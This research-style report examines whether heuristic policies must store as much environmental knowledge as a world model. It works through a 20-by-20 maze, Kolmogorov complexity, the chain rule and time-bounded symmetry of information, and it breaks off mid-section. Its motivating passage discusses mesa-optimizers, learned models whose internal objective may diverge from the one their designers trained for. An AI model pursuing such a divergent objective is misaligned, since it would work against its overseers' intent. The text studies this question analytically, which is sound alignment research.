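# Whether heuristic policies must encode the same environmental knowledge as a world model

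## Policies, world models and the length of a description

An artificial agent can predict the results of several actions and take the one with the best predicted result, or it can use rules that map its observations directly to actions. Planning by prediction requires a world model, a description of the environment that adds to the length of the agent's program. Rules appear to avoid this added length, but a common objection is that rules that work well in an environment must reflect its structure. They would then contain the same facts as the world model, and those facts would add length to both kinds of program. The dispute matters because some arguments about what machine learning produces depend on which programs are short.

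### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and any goal it has been given, to an action. A thermostat has a very small policy, which switches the heating on if the room is colder than the dial setting and off otherwise. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the general form as π(a | h, g), the probability that policy π selects action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an input and acts to achieve whichever goal it is given. The thermostat's policy is goal-conditioned because turning the dial changes the target temperature.

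A world model is a stored description that predicts what state follows from each state and action. For the thermostat's room, it might consist of how fast the room warms with the heating on and how fast it cools with the heating off, but the thermostat contains neither of these facts.

Researchers use "world model" much more loosely than this. Zhu finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. That last usage would settle this report's question by definition, so we need a narrower one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.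 This definition excludes representations of only the current state. In chess, the rules for how the pieces move would qualify, but a record of where they stand would not.

A search-based policy uses a world model to compare the outcomes of several candidate actions, then chooses one. Chess programs that look ahead through a tree of moves and replies work this way, as does model predictive control, a standard engineering method. At each step, the controller uses its model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and then solves the problem again from the new state. Search depends heavily on the model. A commenter on the forum version of a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others observed that search generalizes well only when the agent can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences.

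A heuristic policy chooses actions by applying rules to observations, without comparing predicted outcomes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of tic-tac-toe, which a player can play perfectly by following simple rules. The essay *clarifying mesa optimization* uses the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably relies on habits formed over years of play rather than an elaborate tree search.

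A lookup table is a policy stored as a list with one action for each situation. A table for tic-tac-toe would pair every position with a move. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with a cross, a nought or a blank, and many of them never arise in play, so the list is manageable. Another comment under the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper says that a trained network with enough time and space could turn into a lookup table holding the optimal policy for chess. This is true in principle, but the table would be too large to store in practice.

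These labels describe how a program arrives at its action, and two programs that work differently inside can act identically. In control theory, when a system responds linearly to the controller's actions and the costs are quadratic, the best action is always the current state multiplied by a matrix that an engineer can calculate beforehand. One controller could store only that matrix, while another could store the equations of the system and the costs and solve the remaining problem at every step. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell which controller was running. Hubinger and colleagues likewise define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its input-output behaviour.

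### Description length

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very small description length, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

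For a policy π, K(π) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the whole mapping from observations to actions. It depends only on the policy's behaviour, however an agent produces it. A table and a search program that always act alike therefore have the same K(π), and the length of each is an upper bound on it. Asking whether search is more compact than a table means comparing the lengths of those two programs.

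No general procedure computes K(x), so experimenters use ordinary compression methods as a stand-in. The choice of programming language causes more trouble. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the length of a hypothesis depends on the encoding, so a hypothesis that is short in one encoding may be long in another. The usual answer is that changing the language alters K(x) by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant matters little for very large objects, but for a single small maze it could outweigh all other differences in length. A language with a built-in command for finding shortest paths would shorten a search program, and one with this particular maze built in would reduce the map's description to almost nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to fix one language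 at the start, and that language must contain no facts about the maze.

### A maze and four agents

One example is a maze of 20 by 20 cells, with walls between some neighbouring cells and a single gap in the outer wall as the exit. The maze has no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two cells. An agent moves one cell at a time, north, east, south or west, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall.

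**The one-exit table.** This agent has a list that gives one direction for each of the 400 cells, the first step of the route from that cell to the exit. Before each move, the agent observes which cell it is in and looks up the direction to take. It can start anywhere, but the list only leads it to the exit. Sending it to the north-east corner would require a new list.

The all-destinations table lists a direction for every pair of current cell and destination. The agent observes its cell, receives a destination, and looks up the direction. This is a goal-conditioned policy, but the agent does no planning because whoever compiled the table did it all in advance.

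The **map-searcher** stores a map that records whether a wall stands between each pair of neighbouring cells. The map is a world model in the narrow sense above, since it gives the resulting cell for any cell and any move. The program's search procedure marks the agent's current cell 0, every cell reachable in one move 1, every unmarked cell reachable from those 2, and so on until it reaches the destination. It then traces the marks from the destination back to the agent's cell and takes the first step of that route. The procedure accepts any destination, and it would work unchanged in any other maze if somebody replaced the map.

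The **wall-follower** has no list and no map, and does not observe which cell it is in. It keeps its right hand on the wall, and at each step it takes the first open direction in the order right, straight ahead, left, back. Because the maze has no loops, all its walls connect to the outer wall, so the agent must eventually reach the gap. The route may be long and include dead ends. The rule can fail in a maze with free-standing blocks of wall, because an agent that starts with its hand on such a block may circle it forever.

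When the goal is the exit, the two tables and the map-searcher make the same moves from every cell, since there is only one direct route. They differ in what they store and in what else they can do. The wall-follower differs in its behaviour as well. It takes a slower path to the exit and, unlike the others, observes the walls beside it.

### Why compactness matters

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from the idea of a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model, such as a neural network, that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process that produced the model is also an optimizer, and the model's objective need not match the one the designers trained for.

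Whether training tends to produce models that search internally is an open question, and compactness is one reason to expect that it does. Hubinger and colleagues hold that training generally favours learned models of low complexity, and that a search procedure can be a compressed form of the policy it carries out. If both claims are right, a preference for short descriptions would also favour models that search.

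The first claim has experimental support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute a yes-or-no answer from seven binary inputs. There are 128 input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded the function each draw produced. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, a learner with a weaker bias towards simplicity would nearly always arrive at a complex function.

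They also weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, then trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly. On the remaining 64, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

This is good evidence of a preference for simple functions, but the argument about search requires slightly more. The experiment measured the complexity of the function a network computes, not how the network computes it. A network that had memorized the one-exit table and one that searched a map for the same exit would compute the same function, so they would be assigned the same complexity.

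*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects program length to weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights a little at each step of training. The theorem applies to looped networks, which run the same block of computation repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. The smallest total weight size that such a network needs to compute a function f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f), in suitable units, as K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, grows. A network with the smallest possible weights is therefore close to a shortest program written in another notation. However, the result covers only this best possible network, which training may not find. Looping also lets a network compute for as long as a search takes, whereas the objection in the post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* is based on the fixed computing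 budget of ordinary networks.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as minimizing the total number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. On this account, training can favor a longer hypothesis over a shorter one, but only when there are enough data for it to save more bits in describing them than it adds in length. On the paper's semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple features to complex ones as this account predicts. By the same reasoning, training would favor a longer hypothesis that contains a world model only if there were enough data to offset the extra length.

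Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical that simplicity explains why neural networks generalize. Classical learning theory has theorems linking generalization to the limited flexibility of a whole class of models, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. They criticise the claim that short programs predict well. The case for inner search depends only on the claim that training favours short programs, so it could survive even if they are right. Their point about encodings is harder to answer. In training, the length of a program depends on what the network's architecture makes easy to express, and a search procedure that takes ten lines in an ordinary programming language may be long and awkward when written in weights.

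Suppose training does favour short programs. The map-searcher's procedure is short and would work for any maze, but it needs the map, so the map has to count toward the program's length. Each of its rivals might have to contain as many bits as the map does. The two tables make this plausible, since every entry in them depends on where the walls are. But a programmer could write the wall-follower's whole rule without ever having seen the maze, which makes it doubtful that every rival must contain that much information.

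## The argument that the world model's cost cancels

### How search shortens a policy

Some tasks need a policy whose actions vary between situations in ways that no simple rule captures. A program can list all those actions, or it can contain a search procedure that finds them. Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument is that the procedure can be much shorter than the list, because it encodes only how to find the actions.

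Recording one of four directions takes two bits, so the maze's one-exit table, with 400 entries, takes 800 bits without compression. The all-destinations table has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries and takes 320,000 bits. The map-searcher's procedure for marking cells and tracing a route might take ten lines of code, or roughly 2,000 bits, and it stays about that size however many cells or destinations there are. The procedure is longer than the one-exit table in this maze, but in a maze of 200 by 200 cells that table would take 80,000 bits.

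### The model that search needs

Those figures leave out the map. A 20 by 20 grid has 760 pairs of neighbouring cells, so a map with one bit for each pair takes 760 bits, almost as many as the one-exit table. For an n by n grid, the map takes 2n² − 2n bits and the table takes 2n², so the two stay close at any size. In the 200 by 200 maze, the map and the procedure together take about 81,600 bits, slightly more than the one-exit table, so the saving disappears. They still take far fewer bits than the all-destinations table, because one map serves every destination.

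The main objection to the compression argument is that the world model may be most of a program that searches. Such a program also contains a search procedure and some statement of the goal. The compression argument gives a reason to think that these two parts are short, but not that the world model is.

Programs designed to search show the same dependence. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead using a perfect simulator of each game, because its programmers supplied the rules. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of one part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, said that AlphaZero's search generalizes correctly because it has this simulator. The rules of chess are short, so the simulator is simple to specify. An accurate simulator of a kitchen would need a much longer description. Hubinger and colleagues also mention TreeQN, a neural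 network designed to search a tree of predicted states in its own internal representation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that wasn't designed to search. That network would also have to learn how one state leads to the next.

Another comment on the post raised the issue in a different form. The post contains a simple mathematical model of training, in which a training process has P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the space of possible policies. The environment presents N different kinds of situation. Training can spend f(x) bits on finding a policy that does x bits of optimization of its own whenever it acts, and it spreads what remains over the N kinds. Each situation then receives

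(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and x dominates, so a varied environment favours policies that search. A footnote gave the assumption behind this result: f(x) does not depend on the environment, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere.

The commenter called the assumption "blatantly false" for anything but idealized agents such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and needs unlimited computing power. An efficient optimizer has to contain knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. One of the commenter's examples from computer science was finding the longest path through a network, which is hard in general but easy if the links all have a direction and never form a loop. A solver can be fast on such networks only if it has a method that exploits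 the absence of loops.

A co-author of the post replied that f(x) certainly varies with the environment, and the question is by how much. The co-author suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and much less in how hard a given amount is to obtain. The footnote now has the weaker wording "relatively independent". The commenter reported the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended without either of them offering a measurement.

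Suppose a searcher needs c bits of domain knowledge for each kind of situation, so that f(x) = g(x) + cN, where g(x) is the number of bits the general part needs. Each situation then receives (P − g(x))/N + x − c bits. As N grows, g(x)/N becomes negligible, but c does not shrink. If policies without search did not need this domain knowledge and received P/N bits per situation, search would be worthwhile in a very varied environment only if x were larger than c.

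### The argument in four steps

The cancellation argument denies that policies without search can avoid the cost. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from several posts and comments, and together they run as follows:

1. A competent policy has to respond to the regularities of its environment.
2. A policy can respond to a regularity only if it stores that regularity in some form.
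3. Every competent policy therefore stores the regularities of its environment, whether or not it searches.
4. The bits that hold these regularities add to the length of every competent policy, so only the remaining parts of two policies can make one longer than the other.

If this is right, the objection about the missing model fails. The searcher encodes a world model and the heuristic policy encodes the same facts in another form, so the remaining comparison is between a short search procedure and a possibly long set of rules. In the formula for training, c cancels, and search gains x − g(x)/N bits per situation, the same as when domain knowledge was left out.

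When researchers compare searchers that have different goals, they split each program into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, then focus on the objective because every candidate needs a world model. This is fairly safe when all the candidates search the same environment. The cancellation argument extends this reasoning to policies that do not search, but whether those policies contain a world model is in dispute.

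The argument depends heavily on what "competent" and "stores" mean. It also works only if both policies store the same regularities in about the same number of bits. If one policy stored ten bits about the environment and the other stored ten thousand, most of the ten thousand would not cancel.

### What a policy has to be competent at

A game from the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* shows how much the standard of competence matters. It uses SHA-256, a function that turns any string into 256 bits with no visible pattern. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding an A or a B to the end. After each addition, the function's output replaces the string. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns.

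The commenter who proposed the game meant it as a task in which heuristics could not replace a tree search. The other person in the exchange had claimed that heuristics alone were enough for any level of performance. That person agreed with the commenter and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic".

A lookup table works well in this version of the game. Player 1 moves on five of the ten turns, and only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 sequences of earlier moves can lead up to those turns. A table with one letter for each sequence takes 341 bits and can store the best move for each one. It does not contain SHA-256, which would take several times as many bits to program in a language without a built-in version. A searcher needs that function, so the world model's cost does not cancel here, and the table is shorter than the searcher.

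The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. If the string is 256 bits long, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible starts, far too many for a table. Since the function has no known pattern to exploit, a policy that reliably wins from any start would presumably have to compute it. Every competent policy would then contain the function, so the function's cost would cancel. Both versions follow the same rule, but a competent policy has to handle far more starting points in this one.

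*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* concerns a much broader kind of competence, the ability to steer distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states. The conjecture is that a system with this ability very probably has both an internal world model and a search process. The post presents this as something to prove, and describes the problem in enough detail for its author to judge entries for a prize. According to *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, it would be equally valuable to prove the opposite, that a policy can perform well and robustly with no agent-like structure.

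The cancellation argument depends only on the conjecture's claim about world models. If its claim about search were also true, hardly any competent heuristic policies would be left to compare with searchers. Richens and colleagues have proved a result about world models for policies that can achieve many different goals, but it doesn't establish what a policy with a single goal must contain.

### What it means to store a regularity

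Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of an object that was optimized but does no optimizing itself. The example also helps clarify what it means to "store" knowledge. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and its shape matches the width and thread of the bottle's neck, so anyone holding the cap could measure those dimensions from it. In one sense the cap also reflects the fact that water flows, because it would be useless otherwise, but nobody could work out from the cap how water flows.

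*Convergence Towards World-Models* contains the most direct argument that even crude rules store some information about the environment. It describes the environment as a network of variables, each of which takes a new value at every time step depending on the variables that feed into it. A learner observes some of the variables, sets others, and receives a score that depends on still others. Because the learner starts out knowing nothing, it can only guess rules of the form "if these observations, then those actions", keep the ones that score well, and discard the rest.

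To keep the right rules, the learner or its training process must work out which rules produced the score. Any method of doing this links observations and actions to results, and those links are facts about how the environment works. The author concludes that the learner is already acquiring a world model, if only implicitly, while it guesses blindly.

The argument is convincing that successful rules carry some information about the environment, but it gives no reason to think they carry as much as a world model does. The post counts any set of statistical correlations in the input as a world model, which is a much looser definition than a description that predicts the next state for every state and action. The amount of information can also differ greatly. If a learner tries 1,024 guessed rules and keeps the best, its choice can convey at most 10 bits about the environment, because 10 bits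 are enough to specify which rule it kept. The map of the 20 by 20 maze takes 760 bits. In machine learning, the process that assigns credit is also outside the policy, so some of what training reveals about the environment may never enter the finished policy.

The author then makes a stronger claim. When many variables lie between the learner's actions and its score, the right action depends on all the other variables that interfere along the way. Rules based only on raw observations are no longer good enough, and the learner does better with rules that refer to a modelled state of the environment. Such a rule would use the same world model whether it looked up its response in a table or ran a planning loop.

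A program of this kind stores the model once, and both its rules and its search use that copy. Cancellation would then be straightforward. But the author also allows that some influences reliably offset one another, so that a much simpler function gives the right action. A policy using that function could leave out the offsetting variables, whereas a complete world model would have to include them.

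### Rules that fit an environment and not a goal

If rules mostly reflect the environment and contain very little that is specific to a goal, that would support the claim that heuristic policies must encode the same facts as searchers. A similar argument appears in a widely discussed 2022 forum post on general-purpose search. The post uses "heuristics" to mean rules of thumb that guide a search, not heuristic policies, but the argument could apply to both.

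The post describes a general way to produce such rules, called problem relaxation. It consists of ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the destination, and the length of that line is a rough estimate of the remaining distance. A search can save time by first exploring the cells where the estimate is low.

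The estimate works for any start and any destination. Similarly, somebody with very little free time does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. This rule is much less useful to somebody with plenty of time. According to the post, good rules of thumb work for many goals because they come from stable constraints in the environment that affect nearly every goal within it.

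However, a rule can suit an environment without containing much of its detail. Straight-line distance reflects the maze's flat surface, but it is equally valid for every maze of that size, so it can't be used to reconstruct any of the walls. A searcher that uses it still needs all 760 bits of the map.

Other rules depend heavily on the goal. In a related exchange, a critic of the post's view argued that the estimates used to guide search are very specific to both the goal and the setting. The critic asked why training a network on a single goal would not fill it with rules that help only with that goal. The one-exit table consists entirely of such rules. An entry that sends the agent north from a particular cell depends on both the nearby walls and the position of the exit, so it could be wrong for any other destination.

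### Measuring a policy with the environment given free

A proposal from the literature on goal-directed behaviour goes further and assumes the cancellation from the start. Under this proposal, an agent with a goal differs from one without in that its behaviour has a short description. The length of that description is K(π|D), the length of the shortest program that produces the policy π when given the environmental data D, where the length of D itself is not counted. In the maze, D would be the map.

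A table that pairs each observation with an arbitrary action has no pattern to exploit, so its description length is roughly proportional to the number of observations, even with the map available. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can produce a policy with a much shorter description. Suppose the reward is 1 at the exit and slightly negative everywhere else. A short procedure can read the map, find the exit and assign these rewards, and an ideal learning algorithm can then work out the policy. The same procedure and algorithm would work for a larger maze, so K(π|D) hardly grows with the maze's size. If each cell had its own arbitrary reward, the description of the rewards would be about as long as an arbitrary table.

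The proposal is meant to distinguish purposeful from arbitrary behaviour, and it is reasonable for that. But K(π|D), like K(π), cannot distinguish the one-exit table from a map-searcher heading for the exit, because the two act alike. It also ignores computing time, which is the basis of both the objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* and a comment about chess networks made in response to the proposal.

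This measure cannot test the cancellation argument either, because it leaves out the size of the map. It counts both the map-searcher and the wall-follower as a few lines of code, even though the map-searcher also needs 760 bits of map data that the wall-follower does without.

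## An exact condition for the cost to cancel

To test the cancellation argument, we need to count the map on both sides of the comparison. An equation from algorithmic information theory, the study of description lengths, does this by relating the length of a world model M to the length of a policy π. One of its terms measures the facts about the environment that nobody could recover from the policy.

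### The chain rule

Let K(π|M) be the description length of π when M is given free, like K(π|D) above, and K(M|π) the reverse. There are two ways to describe a model and a policy together. One is to describe the model and add whatever the policy needs beyond it. The other is to describe the policy and add whatever is still missing from the model. Andrey Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that the two totals are the same, up to small terms:

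K(M) + K(π|M) ≈ K(π) + K(M|π)

This is the chain rule for description length, also known as symmetry of information. Both totals match the length of the shortest program that produces M and π together.

A program for M, followed by a program that turns M into π, describes the pair, so the shortest joint description can't be much longer than those two programs combined. The harder half of the proof is to show that it can't be much shorter. *Lecture 3. Relation with Information Theory and Symmetry of Information* proves this by counting. If the shortest joint program has k bits, running every program of up to k bits produces a list of fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ pairs that includes M and π. If M appears in the list with about 2ᵉ different partners, anyone who has M can identify π by its position among those partners, which takes about e bits. At most about 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ᵉ models can have that many partners, so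 M's position among those models identifies it in about k − e bits. The two lengths add up to roughly k.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it remarkable that such a rule holds for individual objects. The equivalent rule in Claude Shannon's information theory concerns averages over a probability distribution. We can apply this rule to one environment and one policy without specifying how likely either was.

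Rearranging it gives the length of the policy:

K(π) ≈ K(M) + K(π|M) − K(M|π)

The left side is the length of the shortest program with this behaviour. On the right, K(M) is the full length of the model. K(π|M) covers what the policy needs beyond the model, such as a goal and a method for turning facts into actions. K(M|π) is the unused model knowledge, the facts in the model that nobody could work out from a complete list of the agent's actions, even with unlimited time. We subtract it because a program can behave the same way without storing those facts.

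*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a closely related quantity to define when a controller contains a model of its world. The condition is K(W|R) < K(W), meaning that the world W has a shorter description given the controller R. Ruffini compares the world's output with the controller on and off. Suppose the controller makes this output Δ bits simpler, and shorter programs have higher prior probability. If W and R share less than Δ bits of information, each missing bit roughly halves the upper bound on the probability of that pair. A controller that removes 100 bits of complexity is therefore unlikely to share only 80 bits with its world. Cancellation requires much more than Ruffini's condition, which a controller could meet by holding 100 bits about a world that takes a million bits to describe.

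### A searcher against a heuristic program

A search-based program contains a world model, a goal of g bits and a planner of p bits. If the model is in its shortest form, the program's length is about K(M) + g + p. A heuristic program with the same behaviour takes at least K(π) bits. Let s be whatever it stores beyond that minimum, so that its length is K(π) + s. Using the chain rule to replace K(π), the two lengths are:

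- **searcher:** K(M) + g + p
- **heuristic program:** K(M) + K(π|M) − K(M|π) + s

K(M) appears in both and drops out when we subtract one from the other. The searcher is longer by

K(M|π) + [g + p − K(π|M)] − s bits.

The bracket is how many bits longer the goal and planner are than the shortest way of deriving the policy from the model. It can't be far below zero, because the goal and planner are one way of deriving the policy. If they are close to the shortest way, the bracket is near zero and the result depends on unused model knowledge, which makes the searcher longer, and s, which makes the heuristic program longer.

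Most of s usually consists of stored consequences, which are results that a program could compute from a world model but that the policy stores to save computation when acting. AlphaZero's trained network is an extreme case. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are simple to describe, yet the weights take up megabytes. A short program could regenerate the weights by repeating the training with the same random numbers, so nearly all of them are stored consequences.

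The model's description length cancels when K(M|π) is near zero, meaning that a short program can reconstruct the model from the policy's behaviour. That short program and the policy's program together describe the model, so the policy's program can't be much shorter than K(M), however it works inside. A heuristic program has no planner, so nearly everything it contains beyond the facts about the environment is stored consequences. The remaining comparison is between the length of those consequences and the length of the searcher's goal and planner.

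### Counting the walls

A maze with no loops is a poor test of this condition, because anyone who knows it has no loops can redraw the whole map from the one-exit table. Joining 400 cells without a loop takes exactly 399 passages. Every cell except the exit has an entry that points through a different passage, so the table identifies all 399, and the remaining boundaries between cells must be walls. The cost therefore cancels even though the policy has only one goal. There are also only about 2⁶²⁰ loop-free mazes of this size, so the map can be stored in about 620 bits instead of 760.

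Suppose instead that we toss a coin for each of the 760 pairs of neighbouring cells to decide whether there is a wall between them. The maze can now have loops, and some cells will be cut off from others. Each table gives the first step of a shortest route. If several directions are equally good, it gives the first of them in the order north, east, south, west. If there is no route, it gives north.

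The map now takes nearly 760 bits. There are 2⁷⁶⁰ possible maps but fewer than 2⁷⁴⁰ programs shorter than 740 bits, so fewer than one map in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

The table for all destinations takes 320,000 bits written out in full, and it reveals every wall. The entry for travelling from a cell to its eastern neighbour shows whether there is a wall between them. If there is no wall, the entry is east, because the agent steps straight across. If there is a wall, the entry is the first step of a route around it, or north if no such route exists. The same test works for southern neighbours, so 760 look-ups recover the whole map. A program of a few lines could do this, so K(M|π) is close to zero.

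The map-searcher's procedure takes roughly 2,000 bits and can compute all 160,000 table entries from the map. K(π) is therefore at most about 2,760 bits, counting both the procedure and the map, and the table's other 317,000 or so bits store results that follow from these. The searcher is more than 100 times shorter than the table. Its map is not a disadvantage, because any program with this behaviour must contain about as many bits as the map does.

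The one-exit table takes 800 bits, slightly more than the map, but it doesn't show where every wall is. If two cells are both cut off from the exit, their entries are north whether or not there is a wall between them. A wall can also leave the table unchanged if it blocks a route that is the same length as the one the table already uses.

A room of two by two cells, with the exit beside the north-west cell, is small enough to check completely. It has four places for a wall, so there are 16 possible maps. These produce only six different one-exit tables. Four of the tables each come from a single map. The other two each come from six maps, and specifying the correct one takes about 2.6 bits. Averaged over the 16 equally likely maps, the one-exit table leaves 1.9 of the map's 4 bits unknown. Each map has a different all-destinations table.

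In the room, a heuristic program can also be shorter than the world model. Someone who knows the rules for making the tables needs 4 bits to specify which of the 16 maps is correct, but at most 2.6 bits to specify which of the six tables is. The table takes fewer bits because it leaves out facts in the searcher's map that never affect a step towards the exit.

The amount of unused knowledge grows with the maze, while the planner stays the same size. Any two neighbouring cells have at least a 1 in 64 chance of being walled in on all six outer sides. When that happens away from the exit, the table can't show whether there is also a wall between them. A 200 by 200 maze has 79,600 neighbouring pairs, and on average more than 1,200 are sealed off this way. Larger sealed-off pockets add more unused knowledge.

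### A searcher with a smaller model

One could reply that a searcher doesn't need to store facts it never uses. It would then be fairer to compare the heuristic program with a searcher that has M′, the smallest model that supports the same behaviour. For the one-exit table, we can build M′ by opening every passage that an entry points through and drawing walls everywhere else. Searching this map for the exit gives the same first step from every cell as the table does. A short program can draw M′ from the table, so K(M′|π) is near zero and the cost cancels again.

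The reply is right about length, but it weakens the claim. M′ is essentially the one-exit table in another notation. It contains walls that don't exist, so it would predict that some moves fail when they would succeed, and it isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. An agent using M′ to reach the north-east corner could take a long detour or find no route at all. If a model only has to be good enough for the agent's own goal, as with value-equivalent models, then the cancellation argument shows only that a policy contains the facts its own behaviour depends on.

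A searcher's model depends on how the searcher acquired it. An agent that explored the maze before anyone gave it a goal would have no basis for leaving out particular walls. It would have to learn the full map, but it could then pursue a new destination without further learning.

### The size of the small terms

The chain rule holds only up to small terms, which can still be large compared with the information in a small maze. *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives sizes for an extremely compact programming language. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. For the easy half of the chain rule, the paper gives an explicit program showing that a joint description need be no more than 657 bits longer than the two separate ones combined.

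That 657-bit allowance is almost as large as the 760-bit map of the 20 by 20 maze, so we can conclude very little about this maze from the general rule and have to count entries and walls directly. A shorter program might reduce the allowance. For the 200 by 200 maze, 657 bits is less than 1% of the map.

The small terms also depend on what the second program receives. If it receives a shortest program for M, the error is a fixed constant, whatever the size of the objects. If it receives only M, the error can grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved. *Lecture 3* shows with an example that this logarithmic term can't be removed. Suppose a random string has a length n that is itself a random number. Having the string saves about log₂ n bits in describing n, because n can be found by counting the string's digits, but knowing n saves almost nothing in describing the string. For a string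 of a million bits, the two savings differ by about 20 bits, which is negligible for most purposes.

### Time limits

The assumption of unlimited computing time is more serious. The proof of the chain rule relies on running every program of up to k bits, and for k = 760 there are more than 2⁷⁶⁰ of them. No real agent or observer could run that many, so the rule might fail when programs have to finish in a reasonable time.

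Cryptography gives a good reason to expect that it does. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose f is a one-way function that gives a different output for every input, and y = f(x) for a random string x. A short, fast program turns x into y. Only one x fits y, so with unlimited time a short program can also recover x by trying every possibility. No sufficiently short program can do this in limited time, because an attacker could then reverse f by running all the short programs until one worked. When time is limited, describing x first and then y can therefore take fewer bits than describing y first and then x.

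*A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if the chain rule, for programs with polynomial time and access to random bits, fails for a substantial share of the pairs that some efficient process generates. The paper cites an earlier result that the time-limited rule holds if P = NP. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so it remains a well-supported conjecture that the rule fails under a polynomial time limit.

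The rule fails for a different measure, due to Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. Detlef Ronneburger proved this failure for ordinary programs in 2004, and *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Oliveira, 2026) states that the error can be proportional to the length of the strings. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) extends the result to programs that use random bits, with an error larger than any fixed power of log n.

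It is less clear whether the rule holds for nondeterministic programs, which can in effect guess correctly. In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that it holds on average for randomized versions of these programs. They also showed that if it held for every pair of strings, several complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different would be the same.

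The order of description matters for ordinary neural networks too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a large collection of chess games, giving either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Both formats contain the same information, but putting the final position first left more bits that the networks couldn't predict and led them to learn more structure. The difference disappeared when the networks had little computing power. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that working out the moves from the final position is hard in the cryptographic sense.

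The part of the chain rule that the cancellation argument needs still holds when programs have a time limit. If one fast program produces the policy and another quickly recovers the model from it, running one after the other produces the model quickly. The policy's program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the model given slightly more time. Recovering the map from the all-destinations table takes only 760 look-ups, so the conclusion about that table also holds for practical programs.

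The reverse inference is no longer reliable. Suppose an agent's world model contains the random string x, and its actions output y = f(x). An observer with limited time can't recover x from the actions, so x looks like knowledge the agent doesn't use. Putting time-limited lengths into the rearranged formula would make the policy appear shorter than the model. But a heuristic program that stores y needs about as many bits as a searcher uses to store x. The model's length therefore cancels in this case, even though no observer could feasibly recover the model from the behaviour.

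## Policies for many goals reveal the environment

The all-destinations table reveals every wall because it has to be right about every destination. Richens and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind, which is the strongest support for the cancellation argument. They showed that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, a short program can work out an approximate world model from its policy alone. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it covers both heuristic and search-based policies.

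### The setting

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always observes the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes environments where a mistake can be irreversible. It also excludes most of the coin-toss mazes, because their walls can cut off some cells.

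A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal's depth, n, is its number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

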